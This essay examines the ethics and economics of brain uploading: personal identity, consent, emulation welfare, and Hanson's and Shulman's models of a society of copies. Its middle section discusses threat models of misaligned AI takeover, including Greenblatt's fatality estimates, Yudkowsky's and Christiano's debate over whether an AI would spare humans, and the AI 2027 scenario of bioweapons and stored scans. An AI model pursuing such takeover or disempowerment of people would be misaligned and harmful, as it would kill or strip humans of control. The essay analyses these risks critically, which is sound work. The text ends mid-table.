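Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. If psychological continuity provides whatever is worth having in survival, Nora gets it when the company starts only the Lisbon copy. Starting the Osaka copy as well doesn't change the relation between Nora and the Lisbon copy, so that relation still contains everything worth having, even though the Lisbon copy is no longer Nora.

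In his view, psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, whatever their cause. Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees, so his view can be applied to the imperfect uploads engineers are likely to produce. An upload that has Nora's character but only half her memories gives her part of what she wanted. One whose faulty update rules slowly change her personality gives her less of it each year.

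The argument will not persuade anyone who denies its starting point, such as defenders of bodily views, who think Nora gains nothing worth having even from a single copy. Others feel that there must be a further fact about whose experiences she will have. If the Lisbon copy faces torture next month and the Osaka copy a holiday, they want to know which Nora should expect. Parfit would tell her to care about both, much as she cares about her own future, and say that once she knows everything about the two copies, there is nothing left to find out. This may be the most defensible answer for cases of branching, because every rival answer makes survival depend on something arbitrary, but it is much less comforting to a hospital patient.

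### Animals and damaged early uploads

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, asks how researchers should act while these questions remain unanswered. For emulated animals, he proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. An experimenter could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave its pain system out of the model.

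The principle works best when there is an animal to compare with. Nobody knows the right comparison for a tenth of a mouse's cortex, or for a model with half of its constants wrong. The principle also needs a lower limit. Sandberg told Live Science that he once wondered whether he had killed something by switching off a neural network on his office computer, then realised that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria under his shoes.

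Early human uploads are likely to be among the badly matched cases. A flawed scan could produce a person with brain damage. Sandberg thinks the upload's makers would have a duty to care for that person, but he is less sure what the duty requires. In remarks reported by Gizmodo, he said that such an upload might have rights and yet lead a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express any wishes, and asked whether its makers should switch it off or store it indefinitely. Storage would stop any suffering and leave open the chance of a repair. But it relies on someone keeping the file safe for decades, and a thorough enough repair might replace the damaged person with somebody else.

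How bad it is to delete a damaged upload also depends on one's view of identity. If a good copy of Nora's scan remains, a follower of Parfit may think that deleting the upload after an hour destroys little more than an hour's memories. On a bodily view, the upload was a new person, and its makers killed that person after an hour.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) follows an imagined emulation called Emma as a company tries to make her safe and useful. The company builds her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. Her early versions run for the equivalent of several million years with little coherence, and then for another million or so in states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. The paper stipulates that she is eventually conscious, so it offers no new argument that emulations are conscious,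 but it shows that the moral case requires little confidence that she is.

Bradley and Saad suggest that it is reasonable to assign at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to go below 1 per cent for interests comparable to an ordinary human's. The last stage of her testing alone lasts about 10 billion subjective years. Even at 1 per cent, the expected total is 100 million years of humanlike life under treatment that nobody would accept for a human. That figure averages a 99 per cent chance that no humanlike interests are at stake and a 1 per cent chance that all 10 billion years count. Someone who distrusts expected values in such cases can still agree that a 1 per cent chance of an atrocity on that scale needs a very strong justification.

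### Consent to a scan that kills

Sandberg compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. A surgeon who proposes a risky operation can usually tell the patient how many others survived it. A scanning company could report how many uploads woke up and recognised their families, but not whether any of the patients survived, because that depends on the arguments above. Consent can still be reasonable when there is little to lose, as with Nora, who gives up a few weeks of life for a chance at more. A healthy 30-year-old would give up decades for the same chance, so an employer or government that pressed such a person to accept would be harder to excuse.

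Nora's signature also has to cover what happens to the uploads, but it may not. If identity depends on the body, the uploads are new people, and she can't consent for them, just as a mother can't consent for her adult daughters. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, makes a similar point about emulations in general. An airline passenger chooses to depend on the pilot for a few hours, but nobody can ask an emulation, before it exists, whether it accepts a life at the mercy of whoever runs it. He still argues that creating a person who is completely in somebody else's power would be permissible if everyone could be trusted to act justly, though plainly wrong in a world of sadists. The real world lies somewhere between, which is why it needs institutions.

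A psychological theorist could object that Nora's upload existed before the scan, as Nora, and agreed. That objection helps the host less than it seems to, because people can normally withdraw consent to what others do to them. A patient who agrees to one operation may refuse the next, and a volunteer can leave an experiment halfway through. If the Lisbon upload is Nora, she has the same right to change her mind, and she now knows what being an upload is like, which she did not know when she signed.

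Branching makes the difficulty worse. Sandberg asks whether a contract applies to both copies when one of the parties is copied. If Nora promised ten years of work in return for the scan, the company might claim ten years from each upload, or ten years in total. She can't have agreed to either arrangement if nobody told her there would be two uploads. Once the copies diverge, the Lisbon upload's consent to having her memory edited doesn't give anyone permission to edit the Osaka upload's memory.

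A host could also try to obtain consent afterwards by altering an upload until it agreed. Bradley and Saad point out that the upload would not have consented to the alteration, and that an upload the host had deceived could not give informed consent. They think a request that would normally do someone serious harm, mainly for another party's benefit, needs much better evidence of consent than a routine request.

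If nobody asks Nora, the kind of wrong done depends on which view of identity is true. The table assumes that the scan destroys her brain and that the uploads are conscious.

| View | One upload started | Two identical uploads started together |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The host has killed her and created a stranger | The host has killed her and created two strangers |
| Psychological continuity, with no branching | She survives, but the host has taken her body and moved her by force | She ceases to exist because of the second upload |
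| Closest continuer | As above, if the copy is close enough | She ceases to exist, because neither copy is closer |
| Parfit | Most of what matters survives, and she has lost her body and her choice | The same, and two people now have a complaint |

If uploads are not conscious, the host has killed her in every case in the table. None of the views makes forced uploading harmless, and a host cannot wait to find out which is right. A government that forcibly uploaded a million people while 90 per cent confident that they would survive would be taking a one in ten chance of killing all of them, which is an expected 100,000 deaths.

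The uploads might later say they are glad the scans happened. If they are the same people the government scanned, their testimony is evidence of how things turned out for them, but it is not consent. If those people died, the testimony comes from different people who owe their existence to the killing.

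## Resource arithmetic and the case that humans would be kept as uploads

A powerful host might upload people who never asked for it to free up the land, air, food and sunlight their bodies need, which it could turn into factories and computers. A host that doesn't care at all whether people survive would let them die as its industry spreads, while one that cares a great deal would leave them where they are. The argument that humans would end up as uploads concerns a host between these extremes, which cares slightly whether people survive but wants their matter and energy for something else. Such a host might keep people in whatever form uses the fewest resources, and software may use fewer than living bodies.

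Most versions of the argument assume that a misaligned AI has already taken over, so they don't involve falling wages or consent to uploading.

### What it would cost to keep people

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) ranks ways AIs could keep humans alive by the resources each would take. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who wrote it, describes it as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He expects that the AIs would probably build up industry very fast and that this would kill everybody by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Preserving Earth by holding back that growth would take the most resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the environment collapses would take fewer, and keeping them only as uploads would take fewer still. Even preserving Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources the AIs could ever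 reach, while uploads might take one trillionth.

These fractions mostly measure delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep slipping out of reach, and a civilisation that sets out later gets fewer of them. Greenblatt gives no derivation, but a rough one is easy. Suppose spacecraft travel at almost the speed of light, c, and can reach any galaxy that is now within a distance R of about 16 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens R by about one light-year. The number of galaxies in range grows with the cube of R, so a delay of t loses this fraction of them:

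f ≈ 3ct / R

The AIs would lose about 1.6 × 10^−11 of all reachable resources if they were delayed by a month. At that rate, it would take more than five years to lose a billionth and about two days to lose a trillionth. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

One electron microscope would currently need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain, so two days is very little time to scan eight billion. A host might come closer to meeting that limit by preserving the brains immediately and scanning them later, while construction went ahead. Nobody knows whether even a very advanced AI could preserve a whole population that fast.

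The formula also assumes a patient host, which values a galaxy it will reach in ten billion years as much as one nearby. An impatient host might consider a month's delay a large loss. So might an AI racing against others, because a rival that didn't stop to build shelters could take a large share of the resources both wanted. Greenblatt adds that a host with a very slight concern for humans might never get round to acting on it. Human organisations are bad at tiny tasks that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work.

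### The odds after a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25 per cent.

He first estimates the risk from industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that people survive the expansion. He raises this survival estimate slightly, partly because he sees a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motivation, and ends with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high proportion of people. He then adds deaths from the takeover itself, in which killing people might help the AIs win, and a small chance that the AIs actively want humans dead.

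A reader who commented on the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 15 per cent in place of 85, the chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient falls from about 70 per cent to 12. Both estimates assume that keeping humans would take few resources, so nearly all of the difference comes from a guess about the AIs' motives.

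None of these figures is the probability that people would be uploaded. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection, which includes people who reject it because they hate what happens to them afterwards. If AIs took over and forcibly scanned everybody, this could therefore add eight billion deaths to his total or none, depending on how the uploads lived and what they thought about it.

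This rule lets him avoid the dispute about identity, but it can't resolve it. If a person is a living body, the scan kills her, whatever she would have thought on reflection. The rule also doesn't specify what she should compare uploading with. Suppose a host ruins the climate and then offers everybody a choice between a crowded shelter and a spacious simulation. Most people might choose the simulation and stand by that choice after years of reflection, although they would have refused it if they could have kept the Earth they had. I would not count that as acceptance, since the host created the emergency that made its offer attractive.

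### Why a low price is not a motive

The numbers in *The Sun is big* and similar arguments are small because of simple geometry. Earth presents a disc of radius r to the Sun, and at Earth's distance d the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts a fraction πr² / 4πd², or about 4.5 × 10^−10, of the Sun's output. Some people find this reassuring, because an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy.

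Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect trade to save Earth. The economic proof that two countries both gain from trade, even if one is better at making everything, assumes that both will go on existing. An AI could instead take the sunlight and use it to make better versions of whatever humans were offering. He compares humans in this position to horses, which were not always worth feeding once cars replaced them.

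Critics of the analogy point out that Arnault does give money away. One estimates his donations at about $100 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of his wealth, which is more than a million times the share that Earth would need. Billions of strangers might each want $77 from him, whereas there is only one Earth. But humans might not be the only ones asking. A commenter imagines every earlier generation of AI also wanting a planet, with at least as good a case.

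Yudkowsky makes a narrower point than many of his critics suppose. He says that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everybody alive. An AI that wanted to provide this power could do so easily. If doing so takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, we can work out how little it would have to care about people to keep them alive, but we can't infer from that figure whether it would care about them at all.

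Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks an AI would quite likely have some concern for humanity. In the discussion under Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. For humanity, a trillionth of its resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI's preferences are as messy as ours, at least one of them might concern the civilisation that built it.

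Christiano still gives about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He worries most about war between AI systems, where a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources. He also notes that an AI might instead slightly dislike having humans around.

Soares doubts that a weak preference about humans would protect the humans who exist. Replying to Greenblatt under the name So8res, he argues that such a preference would probably be distorted, and that existing people would be unlikely to satisfy it best. In a comment under his own post, he compares this with humans who set out to preserve the environment but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so might produce something that only resembles the nature they began with.

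This objection is particularly serious for uploads. A host that wanted to turn living people into something it liked better would have to replace them or operate on them, but it could edit an upload and keep a backup in case the change went wrong. One can answer that a host with any real concern for people would notice when they hated its help, and stop. But a host might make a long series of small changes, each of which the upload accepted, and end with somebody the original would have found appalling.

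I think Christiano has the stronger argument about whether an AI would care about humans at all, because no one has given enough support for confidence that a complicated mind would have no preferences about them. But Soares seems right that there are many ways to care slightly about humans, and only some of them involve keeping a particular person alive with their character intact.

### Stored scans are cheaper still

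If the host wants to use as few resources as possible while people can still be said to survive, it could scan everyone, save the files and never run them.

This happens in one ending of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In mid-2030 an AI that controls most of the world's industry releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone. Robots then scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 the scans sit in a memory bank alongside the genomes of plants and animals, while data centres and laboratories cover Earth. The AI has also bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like surroundings all day and approve of everything the AI does, which is the kind of distortion Soares expects.

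AI 2027 remarks in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people "actually died". On a psychological view of identity, that would depend on whether anyone ever ran the stored scans, and nothing in the story gives the AI a strong reason to run them. The scenario is also fiction, and by its own account it guesses at the strategy of systems far more capable than people. It illustrates how stored scans might come about, but it isn't evidence that they will.

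Stored scans would take up a lot of room. At the earlier estimate of 2.7 petabytes for one person's synapses, a scan would fill 90 of today's 30-terabyte hard drives, which together weigh about 60 kilograms, roughly as much as the person. Scans of the whole population would need about 1,400 times the world's present storage. But drives can be switched off when nobody is reading them, so they would use almost no energy, and better storage technology would take up less room.

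We can state more exactly what kind of host would choose running uploads. Let v be the value it places on keeping people in a given form, and c the cost of doing so, both as fractions of its resources. It prefers running uploads to the alternatives only if both of these are true:

v(running) − v(stored) > c(running) − c(stored)

v(bodies) − v(running) < c(bodies) − c(running)

So a host that keeps humans as running uploads must care enough about human experience to pay for the electricity, but too little about people's wishes to let them keep their bodies. A host that valued humans as a record of the past would store them without running them. One that wanted to respect their wishes would let the many who preferred to keep their bodies do so, and could probably afford it. Running uploads would suit a host that wanted as much human experience as possible for its money, or one that expected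 a buyer to pay for conscious uploads.

Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, although he doubts this is as likely as Greenblatt seems to think. He calls such outcomes "death-flavored". The aliens might buy several copies of the same person, wait billions of years before running one, or alter a copy before running it.

Storage could also be temporary. *Permanent Disempowerment Is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, argues that humanity will probably survive, but with only a tiny share of the universe's resources and no prospect of ever getting more. In the discussion under the essay, its author suggests that the course using the fewest resources might be to digitise everybody early, when each month of delay wastes resources, and later either run them as uploads or rebuild their bodies. If an AI were willing to spare even less, everyone now alive would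 die, but it could keep genetic data and archives of the internet and use them to raise a new humanity in a society of AIs pretending to be people.

The essay gives rough odds of 20 per cent for human extinction and 2 per cent for humans getting a significant share of the universe. Most of the remaining probability goes to humans surviving on very few resources. The essay argues that such a life might be good, because an advanced AI would have no use for human labour and so no reason to treat people as farmers treat hens. The argument also assumes that the AI cares about humans a little and in roughly the right way.

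### The energy bill for eight billion uploads

Greenblatt's ranking puts uploads below bodies, but on present hardware they would use vastly more energy. An upload that needs 20,000 chips at 700 watts each draws 14 megawatts. For 8.2 billion people, the total is:

8.2 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^7 W ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 W

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so the uploads would need electricity equal to roughly two-thirds of that. Solar panels convert only about a quarter of the light that hits them into electricity, so even panels covering the whole planet would not be enough. Cooling would require additional power.

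A living brain uses about 20 watts. If an upload could run on the same power, uploads of the whole population would need 164 gigawatts, about a fifth of what people's bodies use now. The table compares the options.

| Form in which the host keeps people | Power for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| Earth as it is | 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight |
| Bodies, at the present use of energy | 1.9 × 10^13 W |
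| Bodies, counting only metabolism | 8 × 10^11 W |
| Running uploads, on present chips | 1.1 × 10^17 W |
| Running uploads, at a brain's 20 W | 1.6 × 10^11 W |
| Stored scans | close to zero |

Humanity uses about 19 terawatts, or 2,300 watts per person, for everything from heating to steelmaking. At 14 megawatts per upload, the hardware would have to become about 6,000 times more efficient before an upload used less than a person's present share. It would have to become 140,000 times more efficient to use less than the 100 watts a body needs, and 700,000 times more efficient to match the brain's 20 watts.

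If efficiency doubled every two years, the 6,000-fold gain would take about 25 years and the 140,000-fold gain about 34, but the doubling might not continue for that long. The brain proves that a physical system can do this work on 20 watts, though a digital computer may have to perform many operations to reproduce one event in a synapse. On the other hand, the figure of 20,000 chips is based mostly on how much memory each chip has, and engineers could design hardware that stores synapses much more efficiently than an AI chip does.

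A host could also save energy by keeping most uploads paused and giving each a turn on the chips. With today's technology, this could bring the average power per upload down to 2,300 watts, but each upload would then be awake for about 14 seconds a day. The uploads would not feel the pauses, but the outside world would seem to them to run about 6,000 times faster than normal. There is therefore no sharp line between running uploads and storing them as scans, and a host under pressure to save energy could move gradually from one to the other.

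### Why uploading might save nothing worth having

Even these enormous quantities of energy hardly matter to the patient AI that Greenblatt has in mind. *Permanent Disempowerment* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, giving humanity the Sun forever would take one part in 4 × 10^20 of the reachable stars. A month's delay at the start would lose billions of times more.

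This leads to the opposite conclusion about uploads. The main drawback of keeping people in their bodies is the time needed to build shelters and move people into them. For uploads, it is the time needed to round people up and preserve or scan them before they die. These delays could well be similar, and once they are over, the host has enough resources to feed everybody. By Greenblatt's own figures, if shelters delay the host by a month and uploads by two days, uploading saves only about 15 trillionths of the host's resources.

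A host that cared only about survival would choose uploads over bodies if it were willing to devote between about one and sixteen trillionths of its resources to keeping people alive. Below that range, it would let people die or store them. Above it, the host would have enough to provide shelters, but might still upload people to save resources if it were indifferent to how they lived. Even the smallest preference for doing what people wanted would outweigh so small a saving. I find this a strong objection to the claim that cost alone would push a patient AI to upload everyone. The objection is much weaker for an AI in a race or a host confined to one solar system, because energy and time would both matter.

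Safety is another possible motive. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one powerful AI could build another, and argues that taking people apart would be easier than watching them all. A host that wanted people alive could get the same protection by running them as uploads with no access to the physical world. *Permanent Disempowerment* mentions much the same arrangement as a way to make humanity harmless. These uploads would be fully confined, even if the host were generous with everything else.

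But guarding humans in physical bodies might also take few resources. In the discussion of Soares's post, Carl Shulman argues that an advanced civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every human without using many resources compared with those needed to keep the human alive. A host's choice between guards and a sealed computer might depend on how far ahead it planned. Guards would need to be very reliable to prevent every secret attempt to build an AI over billions of years, whereas uploads without access to hardware would have far fewer means of building one.

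### If humans stay in charge

There is a similar debate about futures in which no AI takes over. Some people expect a technologically advanced humanity to use the Sun for computing, either by collecting its light or by taking it apart for fuel and material. The Sun contains almost all the matter within four light-years, and on this view, leaving it to shine into empty space would be the largest waste in history. If computing is the best use of matter, moving people into computers may seem the obvious next step.

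Critics reply that most people would want to keep living on Earth, in bodies, and to have children who could do the same. Groups that wanted this would also tend to have more children there than other groups, so the wish is unlikely to die out. It is hard to imagine a majority voting to demolish Earth, and in a decent democracy a bare majority would not be entitled to impose this on everyone else. The critics suspect that a government that went ahead anyway would also rule badly in other ways. Supporters answer that majorities have opposed many changes that turned out well, such as denser housing. That comparison seems weak to me, because someone who dislikes a new block of flats can stay in their own house.

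The supporters also argue that waiting loses resources. One of them estimated that a two-year delay would lose 0.00000004 per cent of the universe, or 200 galaxies. The percentage agrees with the formula above, but if about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, it comes to one or two galaxies, not 200. Two galaxies still contain hundreds of billions of stars, and somebody who values future lives equally wherever they occur may think that a very large loss. Someone else may reasonably ask who is worse off if nobody ever reaches them.

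Using the Sun and uploading the population are separate decisions. A civilisation that had enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, or light Earth artificially with less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Dismantling the Sun would also be slow. Lifting all its matter against its own gravity would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in 20 million years, so finishing within 10,000 years would require about 2,000 times the Sun's power output.

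Turning Earth into computers would force people to leave their bodies or move elsewhere, but Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass. Anyone who wanted to preserve Earth could mine Mercury and the asteroids instead, as a footnote to AI 2027 observes about the AI in its scenario. A government that stayed under democratic control could start there and upload only volunteers. It would also have time to find out how faithful the first uploads were before anyone proposed to dismantle Earth.

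## Economic models of a society of copies

Even a society that uploaded only volunteers could end up with billions of people who can barely pay for the hardware they run on. Hanson reached that conclusion in 1994 and extended it to careers, cities and politics in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulation has become cheap and then applies ordinary economics. He called the scenario "rather likely" in 1994, but the analysis doesn't depend on that. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the scenario might not happen but has at least a 1 per cent chance, which he considers enough to justify a book.

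### How copying lowers wages

Suppose a contract lawyer uploads herself. Running one copy of her costs $2 an hour, and clients pay $50 for an hour of a lawyer's time. Both figures are invented, and running a copy on present chips would cost about $40,000 an hour. A new copy who earns $50 has $48 left after paying for her hardware, so she can repay a loan for the machine and still think her life worth living. A lender who sees this will pay for another copy.

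Now suppose 100,000 lawyers were already working, and clients always spend $5 million an hour on legal work, however cheap it gets. Once copying doubles the number of lawyers, each earns $25 an hour. At 333,000 lawyers the wage is $15, and biological lawyers who can't live on that leave the trade. Copying stays profitable until 2.5 million lawyers earn $2 each. If clients spent more as the price fell, copying would stop at a larger number, but the wage would still be $2, because it depends on the cost of adding one more copy.

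Hanson gives a fuller rule in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Written as a formula, a copy's pay over her career, W, falls to:

W = H + T/n + e

H is the cost of her hardware and power over that career, T is the cost of training the first copy, and n is the number of trained copies. The last term, e, is the extra pay needed to attract a second productive upload into the trade. If training cost $1 million, it would add only 40 cents to the career pay of each of 2.5 million copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once 1,000 people's scans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In this example, that means $8 an hour at most.

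If an upload costs $2 an hour to run, a wage of $2 an hour supports only a copy who never rests. An upload who works for eight hours and spends the other sixteen sleeping and seeing friends costs $48 a day, so she needs $6 for each hour of work. A copy who starts fresh in the morning and ends with the shift needs only $2. Hanson therefore expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, although they lose the chance to learn from it. To afford sixteen hours off, an upload has to be three times as productive as a short-lived copy or find another income.

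*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the pre-industrial farming economy by Y = A F(T, L), where output Y depends on technology A, land T and labour L. Land was fixed, so each additional worker added less output, and the population grew until a worker produced just enough to survive. Industry made labour scarce because machines multiplied much faster than people did. Uploading could end that scarcity by letting factories produce workers as quickly as machines.

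The economy could still become very rich. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that growth is slow today because there are soon too few skilled people to operate new machines. If factories could make workers as well as machines, an economy that doubles about every fifteen years might double every month. His colleague Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib (2016) that zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent this, and says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the annual growth rate. Caplan's doubts seem reasonable, but slow growth would not protect wages. As Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains, if workers multiply much faster than buildings and equipment, each new worker adds less output and pay falls.

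In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson finds that wages might rise before they fall. While machines are expensive and do only a few jobs, they make the remaining workers more productive. Wages start to fall once machines take over most jobs.

Clients gain most clearly, since they get 25 times as much legal work for the same money. Hardware owners gain while machines are scarce. If there are only enough machines for 500,000 lawyers, the wage is $10, and copies will bid the rent up to $10 for a machine that costs $2 to run. The owner keeps the other $8 until factories have built enough machines to meet demand. After that, copies still spend their whole income on hardware, but competition leaves hardware owners with only a normal profit.

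### Why most uploads might descend from a few hundred people

A host pays $2 an hour whichever lawyer it runs, so it will prefer the best one. Suppose that one lawyer does 25 per cent more work per hour than any rival. Two million copies of her could meet all client demand at $2.50 an hour each, and nearly every lawyer would be a copy of her. Whoever controls the copying, whether the lawyer or an investor, would collect 50 cents an hour per copy, or $1 million an hour in total. If her copies multiplied freely instead, competition among them would eliminate this margin, and work that used to earn $2 would earn $1.60. No other lawyer could then pay for hardware, so nearly every lawyer would still be a copy of her.

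The expense of scanning adds to the advantage of a few originals. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the result N times would probably take far fewer resources than scanning N people. Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for each later human scan strongly supports this point. The earliest uploads would also have more experience and a record that lenders could check. In 1994, Hanson thought that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. He also thought that delay would increase this inequality, because cheaper hardware would let the first uploads multiply and learn faster.

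He has since suggested larger numbers. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that most uploads would be copies of the best few hundred humans. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to 1,000 clans, each consisting of all the copies of one person. None of these numbers comes from data. They depend on how many different talents the economy needs and how much one person can learn, and Hanson accepts that the members of a large clan might think too much alike for creative work. But if he is even roughly right, an economy could run billions of uploads that include almost nobody now alive.

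Hanson also expects lenders to look for capable people who value life even when it is hard and will work for very little, since they can repay the largest loans. Caplan thinks this selection would go much further. He suggests that if hosts copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they would choose humble workaholics who never complain. He thinks hosts could also hold them as slaves and threaten them with pain. In another Econlib post, he adds that most people would feel little sympathy for uploads, so hosts would treat them according to self-interest.

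Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. He adds that the first scans would kill the person scanned, so the first people uploaded either expected decent treatment or were murdered. His best-known reply is that slavery becomes less profitable as wages fall. If an upload costs $2 an hour to run, an owner who pays it nothing keeps $48 an hour when the wage is $50, but nothing when the wage is $2. This weakens the motive for slavery only after wages have fallen, so the first uploads would be in the most danger. It also leaves open how hard an employer could make a legally free upload work when the alternative is to be switched off.

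### What happens to biological humans

Hanson expects biological humans to lose nearly all their jobs, because uploads are too similar to them to leave many tasks that only humans do well. But humans would initially own everything the new economy grew from, including shares, land and patents. In his account they become comfortable retirees whose wealth grows quickly, even as it becomes a smaller share of the world's total. If the economy doubled three times, $100,000 in a fund that kept pace would become $800,000.

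People who owned nothing would also have no wage. Hanson told Gizmodo that they might or might not receive charity from other humans, and that charity from uploads might consist of an offer to become one. Economic pressure could realistically produce uploads this way, though the newcomers would join a labour market where wages had already fallen to subsistence level. Governments could instead tax uploads and share out the proceeds. Hanson prefers this to a ban, but notes that, counted per copy, it would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich.

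Hanson describes humans in this future as "marginalized". Caplan thinks that is the wrong word for people who own most of the economy, but he doubts they would keep their property. He calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the risk would be about 40 per cent in a single calendar year, because millennia would pass for the uploads in that time. This risk comes almost entirely from the assumption that uploads run very fast. Caplan's figure implies about 100 generations a year. At the thousandfold speed Hanson considers typical, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be 18 per cent. At the fivefold speed that present chips might allow, it would be 0.1 per cent.

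### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Most people would hate to be a copy that is deleted when its work is done, but Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour the few who don't mind. People work much better at some moments than at others, so a host could save an upload at her sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion, because one who wanted to live would try to escape.

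Deletion also helps with training. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could test simulated drugs or surgery the same way. Most of these experiments would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a rare success would benefit every later copy. These gains accumulate, so Shulman considers them more important than those from fresh workers.

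The group can also trust its members, because it can test a saved copy's loyalties exhaustively, make any number of copies with the same loyalties, and replace each copy before experience changes its loyalties. Because the members share aims, they would also avoid making so many copies that they destroyed their own profits, without the contracts and courts that a group of self-interested copies would need.

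According to Shulman, some people today would already accept deletion if copies of them survived. Someone who agrees with Parfit about personal identity may regard deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a close copy survives. A soldier who would die for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could continue her projects.

In the last step, selection favours lineages willing to accept deletion, without anyone having to change their mind or threaten anyone. Suppose that such a lineage gets 20 per cent more work from the same hardware. Employers pay for output, so the price of what used to be an hour's work drops from $2 to about $1.67. Uploads who want to survive as individuals still need $2, so they lose their hardware to the lineage. A country could forbid such lineages, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that allowed them, unless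 a worldwide authority enforced the ban.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that shared values are hard to maintain and mostly unnecessary. Organisms and companies enforce loyalty much less well in large groups than in small ones, even though large groups would gain a great deal from it. Repeatedly returning to one saved mind would also lose what its copies learned in different jobs, because there may be no way to merge a good surgeon with a good accountant. Uploads could get most of Shulman's gains through property and contracts instead. The original could agree in advance that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself.

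Hanson makes a good case against groups that span the world, but a much weaker one against deletion. He also expects most workers to be temporary copies. His contracts have a weakness that Shulman's groups avoid, because a person who accepts the terms in the morning may feel differently in the evening, when somebody has to enforce them. The two approaches might well be combined, by selecting people who keep such promises and using courts to enforce the promises that others break.

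### Could competition remove what makes life worth living?

According to Shulman, Nick Bostrom warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. This kind of selection could have that result even if no one wanted it. Suppose an edit makes uploads 5 per cent more productive but unable to enjoy anything. At subsistence, a lineage that refuses the edit can't afford its hardware, so only lineages that accept it remain. They then have less to lose by accepting the next edit.

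Hanson answers that brains are too complicated for anyone to strip in this way, at least in the early period he describes. He expects uploads to have weaker interests in art, sex and parenting, but not to lose any large human capacity. He also argues that productive people tend to be happy, and that uploads would never be hungry or ill. Beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running a brain.

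This answer is reasonable for the first uploads but less reassuring for later ones, because Shulman's training experiments could find useful edits without anybody understanding why they worked. Hanson himself suggested in 1994 that somebody might try the software equivalent of drugs or torture on copies, restarting from the same state each time. He also expects evolution to remove spending that doesn't eventually pay for itself. Uploads would then get holidays only if the time off made them work better, not simply because they enjoyed it.

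### When AI costs less than an upload

All of this assumes that employers need uploads. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. He told Gizmodo that, at the rate of progress veteran researchers reported, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has since advanced far faster, and on the timelines given earlier, human-level AI would probably arrive before uploads.

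A 2,000-word memo might take a skilled person three hours to write. A language model would write it in about 3,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Worker | Assumed price | Cost of the memo |
|---|---|---|
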